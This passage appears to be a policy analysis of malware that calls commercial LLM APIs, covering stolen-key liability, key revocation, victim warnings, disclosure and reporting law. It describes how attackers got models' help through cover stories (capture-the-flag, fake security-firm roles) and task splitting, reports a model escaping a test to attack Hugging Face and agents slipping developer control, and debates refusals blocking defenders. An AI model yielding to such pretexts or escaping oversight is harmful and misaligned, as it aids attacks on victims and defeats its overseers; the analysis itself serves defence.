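The standard contracts mostly put the loss on the customer. OpenAI's terms have long made customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. Amazon's cloud agreement does the same, whether or not the customer authorised the activity, except for losses that Amazon causes by breaking the agreement. Google does not refund Gemini customers' prepaid credits unless they switch to paying in arrears. Google Cloud's general refund policy applies to customers who already pay in arrears. A customer whose key is stolen can ask the provider to cancel the charges, but generally has to rely on the provider's goodwill.

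There is a reasonable case for charging customers when someone uses their stolen keys. The customer decides where to keep the key, and the provider cannot stop a programmer from pasting it into a public web page. If theft cost customers nothing, some would take less care. A few would sell access to their own accounts and then report the keys stolen, and the provider would find it hard to prove otherwise. Honest customers would pay for these losses through higher prices.

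The case for making the provider bear the loss is that it can limit the loss much more cheaply than the customer can. It sees requests as they arrive, sets the default cap, and can stop a key within minutes, while the customer may first learn of the theft from the bill. There is a precedent in US credit card law, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50 and so gives banks a strong reason to spot fraud early. Most people still look after their cards despite the limit. The limit does not cover a model provider's bill for use of a stolen key, even though a key can run up a much larger bill than most cards.

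Some customers are also much less to blame than others. A customer in *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* says that a thief used a Google Maps key from 2018, which had gained access to Gemini automatically. The customer, who bought Google's services through a local reseller, says that Google collected the $19,000 from the reseller while the bill was still in dispute, and that the reseller then put the customer on a payment plan. This is only the customer's side, but if it is accurate, the customer is paying for a risk that did not exist when it created the key, and the reseller had to collect money for a mistake that was not its own.

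A fair rule would split the loss at a sensible spending cap. The customer might pay up to three times its usual monthly bill, and the provider would absorb the rest unless the customer had chosen a higher cap or ignored a clear warning. The business that normally spent $180 would then owe $540 instead of $82,314. It would still have a reason to protect its key, and the provider would have a strong reason to offer a tight cap. Fast-growing businesses would have to raise their caps in advance or accept an occasional interruption. Providers might become warier of small customers with short histories, whose losses would be expensive to cover.

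A refund would help much less for someone whose key ended up in malware like PROMPTSTEAL, because the bill might be only a few dollars. The owner would be more likely to suffer from a revoked key, a closed account or questions from investigators, and none of the standard terms described here compensates for those.

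## Cutting the malware off

A provider that suspects malware is using an account can refuse its requests, slow them down, disable the key, close every account it can link to the attacker, or leave the account active for a while and monitor it. None of these steps removes the malware from the victim's device, because the provider controls only its own replies. A program like PROMPTSPY would stay on the phone after Google stopped answering its requests, and its operator could still use the functions that don't need Gemini.

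### What each step does

| Step | Effect on infected machines | What the attacker learns | Who suffers if the provider is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | The malware misses one reply and may try again | This wording fails | A customer loses one answer |
| Slow the account | Little, if the malware needs few replies | Perhaps nothing, since busy services also slow down | The customer's users wait |
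| Suspend or revoke the key | Every copy with that key stops getting replies | Someone has found the key | The customer's whole product may stop |
| Remove linked accounts | Copies with the attacker's other keys stop too | The provider can connect the accounts | Strangers who share an address or a relay with the attacker |
| Watch | The attack continues | Nothing, if the provider is discreet | A customer whose private requests staff read |

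A refusal can stop an attack even if the malware cannot recognise it as one. PROMPTSTEAL runs whatever the model returns, so if the model refused in English, the malware would pass that text to Windows as a command. Windows would almost certainly return an error, and the malware would have no documents to send. But models do not refuse consistently. A program that sends the same request five times may get an answer once, so a filter that blocks the stored prompt every time is more dependable.

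Human attackers can learn from a refusal immediately. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a China-linked attacker who asked Gemini to identify vulnerabilities on a system the attacker had already compromised. When Gemini declined, the attacker claimed to be taking part in a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking competition, and got useful help. The attacker began many later requests with the same story. Malware with a fixed prompt can't adapt this way unless its author has prepared alternatives. Without them, the author has to notice the failure, find a wording that works and get it to the infected machines.

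Slowing an account works best against attackers who send a lot of requests. It would have hampered GTG-1002, the espionage group, which sent several requests per second at its busiest. PROMPTSTEAL needs only a couple of replies from the model on each infected machine, so delays would barely affect it.

Revoking a key affects every copy of the malware that relies on it, which could be on thousands of machines. Those copies may well keep sending requests with the revoked key, and the provider can log the network addresses they come from. The provider can still count infected machines and collect what it needs to warn their owners after it has stopped helping the attacker.

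A customer whose API key was stolen needs a new one, but the thief may steal that too. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes malware that steals AI credentials from victims' devices and keeps looking for new logins in case the old ones are reset. A replacement key does little good until someone removes the malware from the customer's computer.

To find linked accounts, a provider can look for shared payment details, phone numbers, devices or unusual prompts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports Anthropic's allegation that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to harvest Claude's answers for training Alibaba's own models. That case did not involve malware, but it suggests how many accounts one organisation can run. It is better to close linked accounts together, as long as the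 links are reliable, because an operator who lost them one at a time could work out what the closed ones had in common and change the rest. A shared network address is weak evidence by itself, because everyone in a student residence may have the same one.

### What providers have done

Google found PROMPTFLUX in June 2025, and by November it had disabled the "assets" associated with the activity, a term that covers accounts and cloud projects. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google DeepMind also used the case to strengthen its classifiers and Gemini itself, so that the model would refuse to help with such attacks. This second step matters more in the long run because it also applies to an attacker who returns with a new account. Google does not say exactly when it disabled the assets, and it has published no test of how often Gemini now refuses such requests.

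For PROMPTSPY, Google Threat Intelligence Group again reports that Google disabled the associated assets, but does not mention any change to the model. Disabling the assets would not have stopped the malware for good, since the attacker's server can send it a new Gemini key. But Google also makes Android, and its Play Protect service protects users against known versions of PROMPTSPY by default on phones with Google's services. Google could therefore act on the phone as well as on the account. Few other model providers have any control over the victim's device.

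Google says it generally responds to abuse of Gemini by disabling malicious accounts, presumably including any accounts used by HONESTCUE. CLOSEDQUORUM's public version contains only dummy keys, so the four companies whose models it calls had nothing to revoke. SesameOp used OpenAI's storage but not its models, and Microsoft reported that OpenAI disabled the attackers' API key and the associated account.

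The largest gap in the record concerns PROMPTSTEAL, the only family that attackers are confirmed to have used. Hugging Face does not appear to have said publicly whether it revoked the access tokens, warned their owners or blocked the prompts, and Google's report on the malware doesn't mention any action by the company. Researchers had captured files containing the tokens. Hugging Face could have disabled those tokens within minutes of receiving one of the files, and may have done so without announcing it.

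Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a fuller account of GTG-1002, although in that case people, not malware, were directing the model. It attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software then broke each attack into small technical tasks that looked acceptable individually. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the operators' main role was to approve its next steps.

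Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025, after the sustained activity triggered its checks. Over the next ten days, it mapped the operation's full extent, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate, and worked with the authorities. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began building systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

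Anthropic interrupted the attack while it was still investigating, which seems better than waiting ten days to ban anyone. Even so, ten days is a long time in an operation like this. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and in another, two to six hours to extract and sort a database's contents. Anthropic does not say whether any of the successful break-ins happened after it detected the group, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the investigation period allowed. There were also signs that the group had passed its access to the victims' systems to other teams, who could have continued without Claude.

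A second espionage group, GTG-20006, used Claude to get around antivirus software. Anthropic says its evidence is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. AI agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware. When they had, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. Anthropic found that the targets included more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

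Closing GTG-20006's accounts would have had almost the opposite effect to revoking PROMPTSTEAL's tokens. GTG-20006's finished malware did not need Claude, so copies on victims' machines would have kept working. But the group could no longer have used Claude to rebuild the malware, so each new antivirus detection would have stayed effective for longer. Anthropic says it disrupted the activity but does not say when it banned the accounts or how long the rebuilding went on. ReversingLabs, a security company that tracked the same malware, received five different builds of one component in 25 days. It says it cannot tell from its data whether AI produced them, and a competent programmer could also make a new version every five days.

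### Whether to wait

The argument for watching an attacker before revoking a key is that revoking it early may warn an attacker who has other keys. Suppose a criminal has ten keys, and malware using each key robs 20 people a day. The provider has found one key. If it revokes that key immediately and takes two weeks to find the rest, the criminal will rob 2,520 people through the other nine. If it instead watches that key for three days and finds all ten that way, the criminal will rob 600 people before the provider revokes them.

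These invented figures favor waiting because they assume that waiting leads the provider to the other keys. If there are no other keys, or the provider doesn't find them, 60 people have lost money for no reason. The provider would also have waited knowing that its service was helping to rob people, which is harder to justify to the victims than failing to find keys it didn't know about.

Watching is also less useful against malware that queries an LLM than against a group like GTG-1002. Human operators reveal new targets and methods as they work. A program with a stored prompt sends nearly the same request every time, so the provider learns most of what it can from the text of the first few. The addresses of infected machines are still valuable, but the provider can collect those from refused requests too. Before alerting anyone, it can also search its logs for the same prompt under other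 keys, which might take an hour. If it acts early, it may lose the chance to see which account the attacker opens or steals next.

Five questions should settle most cases:

- Does each reply help the attacker take something from a victim now?
- What does the provider expect to learn that it could not learn from old logs or refused requests?
- Can it make its replies useless without making the attacker suspicious?
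- Can someone warn the victims in the meantime?
- Who has agreed to the delay, and when does it end?

PROMPTSTEAL was copying government documents and sent the same few prompts each time, so a provider that recognised the malware should have cut it off as soon as the provider had searched its logs. PROMPTFLUX could not compromise a machine when Google found it, so watching it for a week would have done little harm. GTG-1002 is the hardest case, because the group was breaking into organisations but every day of activity could reveal another target. Waiting a day or two to cut off particular accounts might have been reasonable if Anthropic could warn the targets it already knew about.

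The last question is easy to neglect, because an investigator who has spent a week on a case can usually think of one more thing to find out. A fixed limit of, say, 48 hours, which only a senior person outside the investigation can extend, would help prevent an open-ended delay.

### Answering with an instruction to stop

LLM-querying malware acts on the replies it receives, so instead of refusing a request, the provider could send back an answer that makes the malware do nothing, or even shut down or delete itself.

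The reply that would stop the malware depends on its family. PROMPTSPY repeats its cycle of taps until a reply indicates success, so Google could end the tapping by reporting success at once. HONESTCUE compiles the code it receives, so Google could send code for a program that opens and immediately closes. A version of PROMPTFLUX with its self-rewriting function switched on might replace itself with an empty file. PROMPTSTEAL runs the commands it receives to copy documents, and it would also run one to delete itself. Against CLOSEDQUORUM, a single provider would have only one of the four votes.

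The closest precedents are clean-ups of botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one attacker's control. In 2011, a US court allowed the authorities to replace the servers that controlled a botnet called Coreflood. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the new server, it received a command to stop the malware. The malware started again whenever the computer restarted, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Within about ten days, requests from American machines had fallen by roughly 90%. In 2023, the FBI went further with Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers. The FBI redirected infected computers to its own servers, which had them download a program that uninstalled the malware.

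A later case is more relevant to providers because a private company could send the command. In 2023, the French security company Sekoia took over an internet address that thousands of computers infected with PlugX, a spying program, were still contacting. Sekoia found that it could order the malware to delete itself, but it recognised the legal problems of doing so on strangers' computers and left the decision to national authorities. French police began a clean-up in 2024. The FBI tested the command, obtained warrants and removed PlugX from about 4,200 computers in the United States.

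A provider that sent the malware a command to delete itself, without a court order, might be breaking the law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to knowingly transmit a command and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. It defines damage broadly enough that deleting even a malicious program might count. Many other countries have similar laws. The provider could argue that the infected machine requested the reply, but the request came from the attacker's program, and the machine's owner never agreed to anything. Even a US warrant wouldn't settle whether the provider could delete the malware from a computer in another country, such as one in a Ukrainian ministry. Harmless answers are easier to defend because they change nothing on the machine, though a provider would still want legal advice before knowingly sending false ones.

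The safety objections are at least as serious. Botnet clean-ups sent a tested command to a program whose behaviour investigators understood. A provider sees only a request, which might come from a hospital's maintenance script with wording similar to the malware's. Refusing that request would give an administrator an error message, but answering it with a command to stop a program or delete files might take down a working system. Even on an infected machine, the command could interrupt ransomware halfway through encrypting a file or destroy evidence that investigators need. Customers would also have reason to worry about a company that had built a way to slip commands into its replies, because a hacker or a government might want to use it too.

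No provider is publicly known to have answered malware in this way. Doing so usually has little benefit over an ordinary refusal, since both deprive the malware of the reply it needs. An attacker might take longer to notice a harmless answer, which could justify sending one when a prompt exactly matches one from captured malware. Commands that change a victim's machine are best left to a court with authority over that machine, with the provider supplying technical help.

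### Where attackers can go instead

Attackers can get round all of these measures if they can replace what they lose. The simplest replacement is another key. Anthropic describes a hacktivist, GTG-50029, who attacked European political parties and related organisations for a month using only stolen keys. The hacktivist's software searched publicly available software packages for exposed keys, tested them and rotated between the working ones, so that each owner's normal traffic helped to hide the attack. Revoking one key would hardly have slowed down either this hacktivist or GTG-50020, a criminal group that automatically switched to a victim's AI keys once it had stolen them.

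Most known malware that queries LLMs is less flexible. A copy of PROMPTFLUX with one hard-coded key would stop getting new code once Google revoked the key, and the author would have to infect the machine again or find another way to update the malware. Even PROMPTSPY can't replace a revoked key if defenders block the attacker's server.

Attackers can also switch to a different commercial provider, as CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to do, or to a server that no provider controls. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default only that computer can use it, but the owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and many have. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelOne's SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 such servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Anyone who finds one that lacks a password can send it prompts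 for free while the owner pays for the electricity.

Nearly half of these servers advertised tool-calling, which lets a model operate other software. At least 201 ran with standard instructions that remove the model's safety limits. The second most common models were from the Qwen2 family, which is closely related to the model PROMPTSTEAL used. More than half of the servers were on the networks of telephone and internet companies, which include home connections, and about a fifth had no clear network type. SentinelLABS points out that nobody can shut all these servers down centrally. A cloud company can close a customer's server, but a model on a home computer may have nobody monitoring it or taking complaints about it.

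The figure of 175,000 overstates how many of these servers would be useful to malware. Over a third appeared in only one observation. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity, and some 5,000 were both capable and online 87% of the time on average. Most of the models were small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so an attacker might have to accept worse code. Malware with one of these addresses built in could also stop working when the owner switched off the server. To prevent this, the attacker would need to keep sending it new addresses through a conventional command-and-control server, which some malware developers hoped to avoid by using a model's API.

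Attackers could eventually put a model inside the malware itself, but *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) concludes that even very small models are still too demanding for widespread use in malware.

Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that state-sponsored groups moved their research to self-hosted models after providers banned them, though it gives no names or numbers. This could mean that bans achieve little, or that the groups now have to pay for and maintain their own hardware, and perhaps use weaker models, while the providers no longer help them.

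Malware that depends on an outside service can be stopped at that service, unlike ordinary malware, which carries all its instructions with it. If Hugging Face had disabled PROMPTSTEAL's tokens an hour before an infected email reached a ministry, the program would have opened, appeared to generate images and stolen nothing, unless it had another token to try. The attackers would have had to find out why and send another email, giving the ministry more time to notice the first one. A ban is most valuable when it is fast, because one imposed after the documents are stolen protects only later victims. It also takes much less work than cleaning thousands of machines, so it can be worth doing even if the attacker comes back within a week.

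### The cost to defenders

Stricter filters also block people who are trying to stop attacks. The best-documented case is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Talos attributes it to an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped from a test in which OpenAI had deliberately removed the model's safeguards. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew which model was responsible, describes a swarm of automated agents that took thousands of actions.

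Hugging Face wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face does not name the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

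It is unclear how much the refusals slowed the response. Talos says that the switch caused a delay. Hugging Face doesn't mention one, and says that with AI it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Any delay was probably short, because few companies are better prepared than Hugging Face to run an open-weight model at short notice. A hospital or a town council in the same position might have had to read the log by hand.

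Talos argues that refusals like this give attackers an advantage, because defenders lose time to them and attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is too strong as a general claim, because refusals can hinder attackers too. GTG-1002's operators had to invent a cover story, and PROMPTSPY's author disguised the malware's requests as geometry. But GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for a security company, which is what an honest investigator would also tell the model. A filter that checks only the request has to allow both or refuse both. Hugging Face itself says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

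A filter that blocks prompts stored in malware would also block a ministry technician who had found PROMPTSTEAL and asked a chatbot to explain its prompt. If the provider banned accounts for matching the filter, the technician's whole department could lose access in the middle of an attack. The provider can reduce this harm by blocking only the matching request and having a person review the account before suspending it, unless the same prompt is arriving from many machines at once.

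Verification programmes help security professionals who join before an attack. Even Anthropic's two-day target for its basic tier may be too slow for anyone who applies during one. The attack on Hugging Face ran for about four days, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. SANS advises defenders to test a capable open-weight model in advance rather than rely on a provider to grant an exception. Talos suggests that organisations measure how often models refuse their legitimate work, and it describes a gateway that automatically sends refused requests to a model the organisation controls. It also proposes that companies in the same industry share the cost of such a model, though it acknowledges that they might all need it at the same time.

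These are sensible precautions for a large company, but small organisations will mostly continue to depend on commercial models. A provider could give their responders an emergency contact, available at any hour, who can relax the filters on one account for a day. An attacker might pose as a responder, so the provider's staff would need to call the organisation back on a number they had found independently. They could also limit the exception to analysing existing logs and code, which would give an impostor little help in running an attack.

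## Warning victims, authorities and other companies

Cutting off an API key leaves the malware on the victim's computer, and the victim often doesn't know it is there. The provider may be the only outsider who knows. It can warn the victim, the police and cyber agencies, other providers, and the public, but each needs different information.

### What each audience can use

Victims need to know which computer to examine. The provider can give them the network address the malware's requests came from, the exact time of each request, and the name of the malware if the provider recognised it. The times matter because hundreds of computers in one building may share an address. If the victim is a ministry, for example, its technicians could search their own records for the machine that contacted the provider at 10:42 and disconnect it.

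A provider can find it hard to work out whom to warn, because it sees an IP address, not a name. Many large organisations register their addresses publicly, so a provider could identify a ministry in minutes. A home user's address usually belongs to an internet company, which knows the customer but may not pass the warning on. A provider with 5,000 infected addresses in 60 countries could hardly write to every victim itself, and many of them would take an unexpected email about malware for a scam. National response teams such as CERT-UA can help, because contacting the owners of infected machines is part of their job. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that sends free daily reports of infected addresses to response teams and network operators, can also help.

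The owner of a stolen key is much easier to reach, because the provider has their email address and billing record. The owner needs to know which key the thief used, when the misuse began, and that the computer where they kept the key may be infected. When NIK C2 uses a victim's own key, the key's owner is also the infected organisation, so one warning is enough.

A late warning may help victims very little. Anthropic describes criminals who broke into a software supplier and, in about 34 hours, took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the Microsoft systems of over 40 companies. A login token lets its holder into an account without a password until it expires or someone cancels it. A company that heard about the theft that day could have cancelled its tokens, but one that first read about it in a report months later could only try to find out what it had lost.

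Police want to identify the attacker, so they need the account's registration details, payment records and login IP addresses, with the original logs to use as evidence. The provider should save these before its systems routinely delete them. A cyber agency is usually more interested in stopping the attack, and it can search other ministries for the same malware without knowing who paid for the API key.

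Other providers can use the malware's stored prompt, the addresses of any relays, and a description of how the attacker opens accounts, but they have little use for the victim's name. The public includes antivirus companies and network defenders, who look for indicators of compromise, the technical traces of an attack. A typical indicator is a file hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that identifies exact copies. Hashes would be a poor way to find PROMPTFLUX if its self-rewriting worked, because each new version would have a different hash. The API key and prompt stored in the malware would be more durable indicators.

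Attackers read public reports too, so the provider should normally cut them off and warn the victims before it publishes anything.

### What the companies publish

Most of what outsiders know about misuse of commercial models comes from reports the companies choose to publish. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all publish them, but in different forms.

| Company | Latest report | How often | Technical detail | Who was warned | Accounts closed |
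|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | *AI Threat Tracker*, 16 November 2026 | Five editions in just over a year | Techniques in a standard format; some malware details | Affected software makers, in some cases | "Accounts and assets"; no total |
| Anthropic | *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, September 2026 | Four since March 2025, plus separate studies | Malware names and indicators for some cases | Authorities and industry partners "where appropriate"; some victims in 2025 | No total in the report |
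| OpenAI | Report on "false front" operations, 8 October 2026 | At least three in 2026 | Indicators shared privately in an earlier malware case | Authorities | Groups of accounts; no current total |
| Microsoft | *Digital Defense Report 2026* | Yearly, plus posts on single threats | Mostly in the separate posts | Customers whom state hackers target | No total known |

Google's reports cover the widest range of attacks on computers. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes the main case in the November edition. The hackers' system compared widely used software before and after a security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, and attacked organisations that had not installed it. Google's evidence included comments in the code and a server that held data from French websites. Google Threat Intelligence Group's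 reports cover other companies' tools as well as Gemini, so they are more useful for defending against attacks than for judging how well Google polices its own model.

Anthropic warns that its September cases are not typical, since it chose the most notable and novel ones. It hopes they will help other developers recognise similar activity. One case shows how companies' reports can complement each other. The espionage group GTG-20006 hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in July. Anthropic was able to add what the group had asked Claude to do.

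OpenAI's latest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers two influence campaigns, from Russia and Iran, and contains little about malware. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the company banned the accounts involved. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), it informed the relevant authorities. OpenAI's August report covered another influence campaign. The case titles in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), refer mainly to scams and influence operations.

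In an earlier, more relevant case, Russian-speaking users developed malware with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI disabled all the associated accounts and shared indicators with industry partners. It found no evidence that its models had given the attackers abilities they could not have got elsewhere. Sharing indicators privately stops attackers from learning which traces to remove, but it also leaves out potential victims, such as a small hospital that belongs to no sharing group.

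Microsoft's annual report covers cyber threats in general. The company publishes more specific findings separately, such as its account of SesameOp and a March 2026 report, "AI as tradecraft", which Data Privacy and Security Insider summarises. Microsoft also provides the operating system and email service that many victims use, so it can often warn them directly, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI rarely have such a relationship with victims.

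None of these reports gives the figures a reader would need to judge how well a provider detects malware. The number of accounts banned for malware would show the scale of the problem, or at least the part the provider can see. Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts and successful appeals on a separate page, but they cover every kind of violation. The number of customers banned by mistake would show how much enforcement harms honest users. Appeals are only a rough guide to this because some people never appeal.

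The most useful missing figure may be the time to detection. A provider that bans 500 malicious accounts, each within a day, has probably prevented more harm than one that bans 1,000 after three months. Once a provider has identified a malware family, it can search its logs for the first matching request and count the hours until it cut off the account. It could publish the median without revealing its detection methods, although the median would exclude malware the provider never found.

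A lawsuit against OpenAI illustrates how much a company's voluntary disclosures might omit. California's attorney general sued in November 2026 over attacks by OpenAI's agents, including the one on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. These are allegations, and they do not concern customers' malware. But if the figures are right, OpenAI's public statements covered only about a third of the incidents.

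### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts contains more numbers than the threat reports. Guru and colleagues took a year of bans for malicious cyber activity and selected the accounts with enough detail to analyse. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack techniques, and matched these to MITRE's standard catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations of 482 different techniques.

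They then scored each account by adding up three factors: how threatening the attacker seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have. Risk formulas often multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues added them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still receive a meaningful score. The score therefore measures how much an account should worry Anthropic and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

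Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare for attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or getting from one computer to others in the same network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

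The 67.3% figure covers people who had Claude help them write malicious programs, most of which presumably did not query a model when they ran.

Banned accounts are also a poor sample of all misuse because they include only attackers who were caught. Better detection could therefore produce the same rise in risk even if attackers did not change. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use a model in each half of a year. In the first half, the provider catches 400 low-risk and 200 higher-risk attackers. In the second half, it again catches 400 low-risk attackers, but a better classifier helps it catch 510 higher-risk attackers. The higher-risk share of banned accounts rises from 33% to 56%.

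Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also see a real change in what attackers asked for. Attempts to list the accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, while malware development and similar preparation fell by 12%. These figures support their view, although better detection of attacks inside networks could have produced the same pattern.

The study included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, which adds another bias. Someone who spends weeks building attack tools with Claude leaves a long record, but a program like PROMPTSTEAL leaves only a few short requests. If Anthropic banned an account for running such a program, the record might be too short to analyse. The study also omits attackers who used only other companies' models or ran their own.

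The study draws on a selection of one company's banned accounts, so it is much better evidence of what attackers do with Claude than of how many there are. It cannot establish its conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is increasing, though that may well be true. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* repeats this conclusion.

### Who found the malware

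Organizations other than the model providers found three of the five documented families of malware that queries LLMs. CERT-UA investigated PROMPTSTEAL after learning of suspicious emails, Google Threat Intelligence Group credits ESET with first identifying PROMPTSPY, and Cisco Talos found CLOSEDQUORUM. Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, but their published reports describe captured files. No provider has publicly said that it discovered any of the five from its API traffic.

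This does not show that the providers' monitoring failed in every case. The public version of CLOSEDQUORUM had dummy API keys, so there may have been no working requests to detect. Prototypes such as PROMPTFLUX may have sent very few. Providers may also have closed accounts that malware used without announcing it, whereas security companies have a commercial reason to publish what they find.

PROMPTSTEAL is harder to dismiss because it was used against real targets and its requests reached Hugging Face. The public learned of it from Ukraine. The requests were probably few and looked ordinary, so it would be unfair to call Hugging Face careless. But there is still no public example of a provider's monitoring catching such malware first.

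Providers should make it easy for outsiders to report malware. A researcher who finds an API key in a malicious file needs an address that someone checks even at weekends, and a reply that confirms what the provider did. The provider can also check its logs and tell the researcher whether the malware is active, which would make the researcher's own warnings much more accurate.

### Sharing between providers

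Attackers often use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described this as increasingly common among the groups it disrupted, and the company's February 2026 report made a similar point. If OpenAI bans such a group and tells nobody, the group can keep using models from another company that has no reason to suspect it.

CLOSEDQUORUM shows why sharing would matter for malware too. If Google recognised and blocked its requests, the malware could still put its decisions to a vote among DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral. If Google also sent the fixed wording of the requests to the companies behind those three models, each could search its own logs that day. The malware would stop getting decisions only if all four companies blocked it and its author had not added a fifth model.

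These companies would find it hard to cooperate. Google is American, Mistral is French, and DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, are Chinese. American agencies have accused Chinese AI companies of systematically copying American models. CyberScoop reports Anthropic's allegation that DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own. If that is correct, Anthropic could also have received questions that malware sent to DeepSeek, although Anthropic's models are not on CLOSEDQUORUM's list.

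American companies already have several ways to share information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023. In 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Hugging Face, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not members. In January 2025 CISA, the US government's cyber agency, published a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents with the government and other companies. Many industries also have an information sharing and analysis centre, where members exchange warnings. In July 2025 the White House's *AI Action Plan* called for an AI centre of this kind.

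A useful warning about LLM-querying malware could be short, with just the fixed part of the prompt, the name of the malware, the dates on which the provider saw it, and how confident the provider was. Companies can share a hash of the prompt to avoid revealing its text, but changing a single character gives a different hash. PROMPTSPY's requests include the contents of the victim's screen, so companies would have to hash only the part that stays the same. Providers can also share the addresses of relays that run on stolen keys, and warn other companies when they find keys to those companies' services.

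Antitrust law makes companies cautious about warning competitors, because competitors who exchange information could use it to fix prices or divide up customers. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack for security purposes. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The act does not protect boycotts or the exchange of customer lists. Google could therefore send OpenAI a malicious prompt with little legal risk, but agreeing with OpenAI on a list of customers to refuse would be much riskier.

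The act has also become less dependable. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it for short periods. Without it, companies could still cite a 2014 statement from the US antitrust authorities that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Privacy law also limits sharing, especially when a warning includes a customer's name or the text of a request.

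A mistaken warning would also probably do much less damage if each provider reviewed the evidence and made its own decision before banning anyone. Suppose one company mistook the plant-identification app's prompt for malware and shared it, and three others automatically banned every matching account. The developer would lose all four services because of one mistake, and might not find out who had made it. Shared warnings should also have an expiry date, since an address that belongs to a criminal's relay this month may belong to a school next year.

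### Whether the law requires a report

Several laws require reports of AI or cyber incidents, and their names suggest they cover malware that takes instructions from a model. To test this, suppose that a large American company provides its own frontier model. In its logs, it finds prompts that PROMPTSTEAL sent from 30 computers at a ministry in a European Union country. The malware has copied documents, but nobody is hurt and the ministry's systems still work.

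| Law | Time limit | Must someone report this case? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay; five days for some cases under its code of practice | Arguably the provider |
| EU NIS2 Directive | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 | Probably the ministry, not the provider |
| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 72 hours | No |

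SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four definitions of such an incident clearly do not fit malware that takes its instructions from a model's API. They cover access to or theft of a model's internal parameters that causes death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and a model that deceives its own developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk.

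The remaining definition is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include a cyberattack. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the model must have acted without meaningful human oversight. Stealing documents from thirty computers would not normally cause close to $1 billion in property damage, even if the documents were very valuable to a spy.

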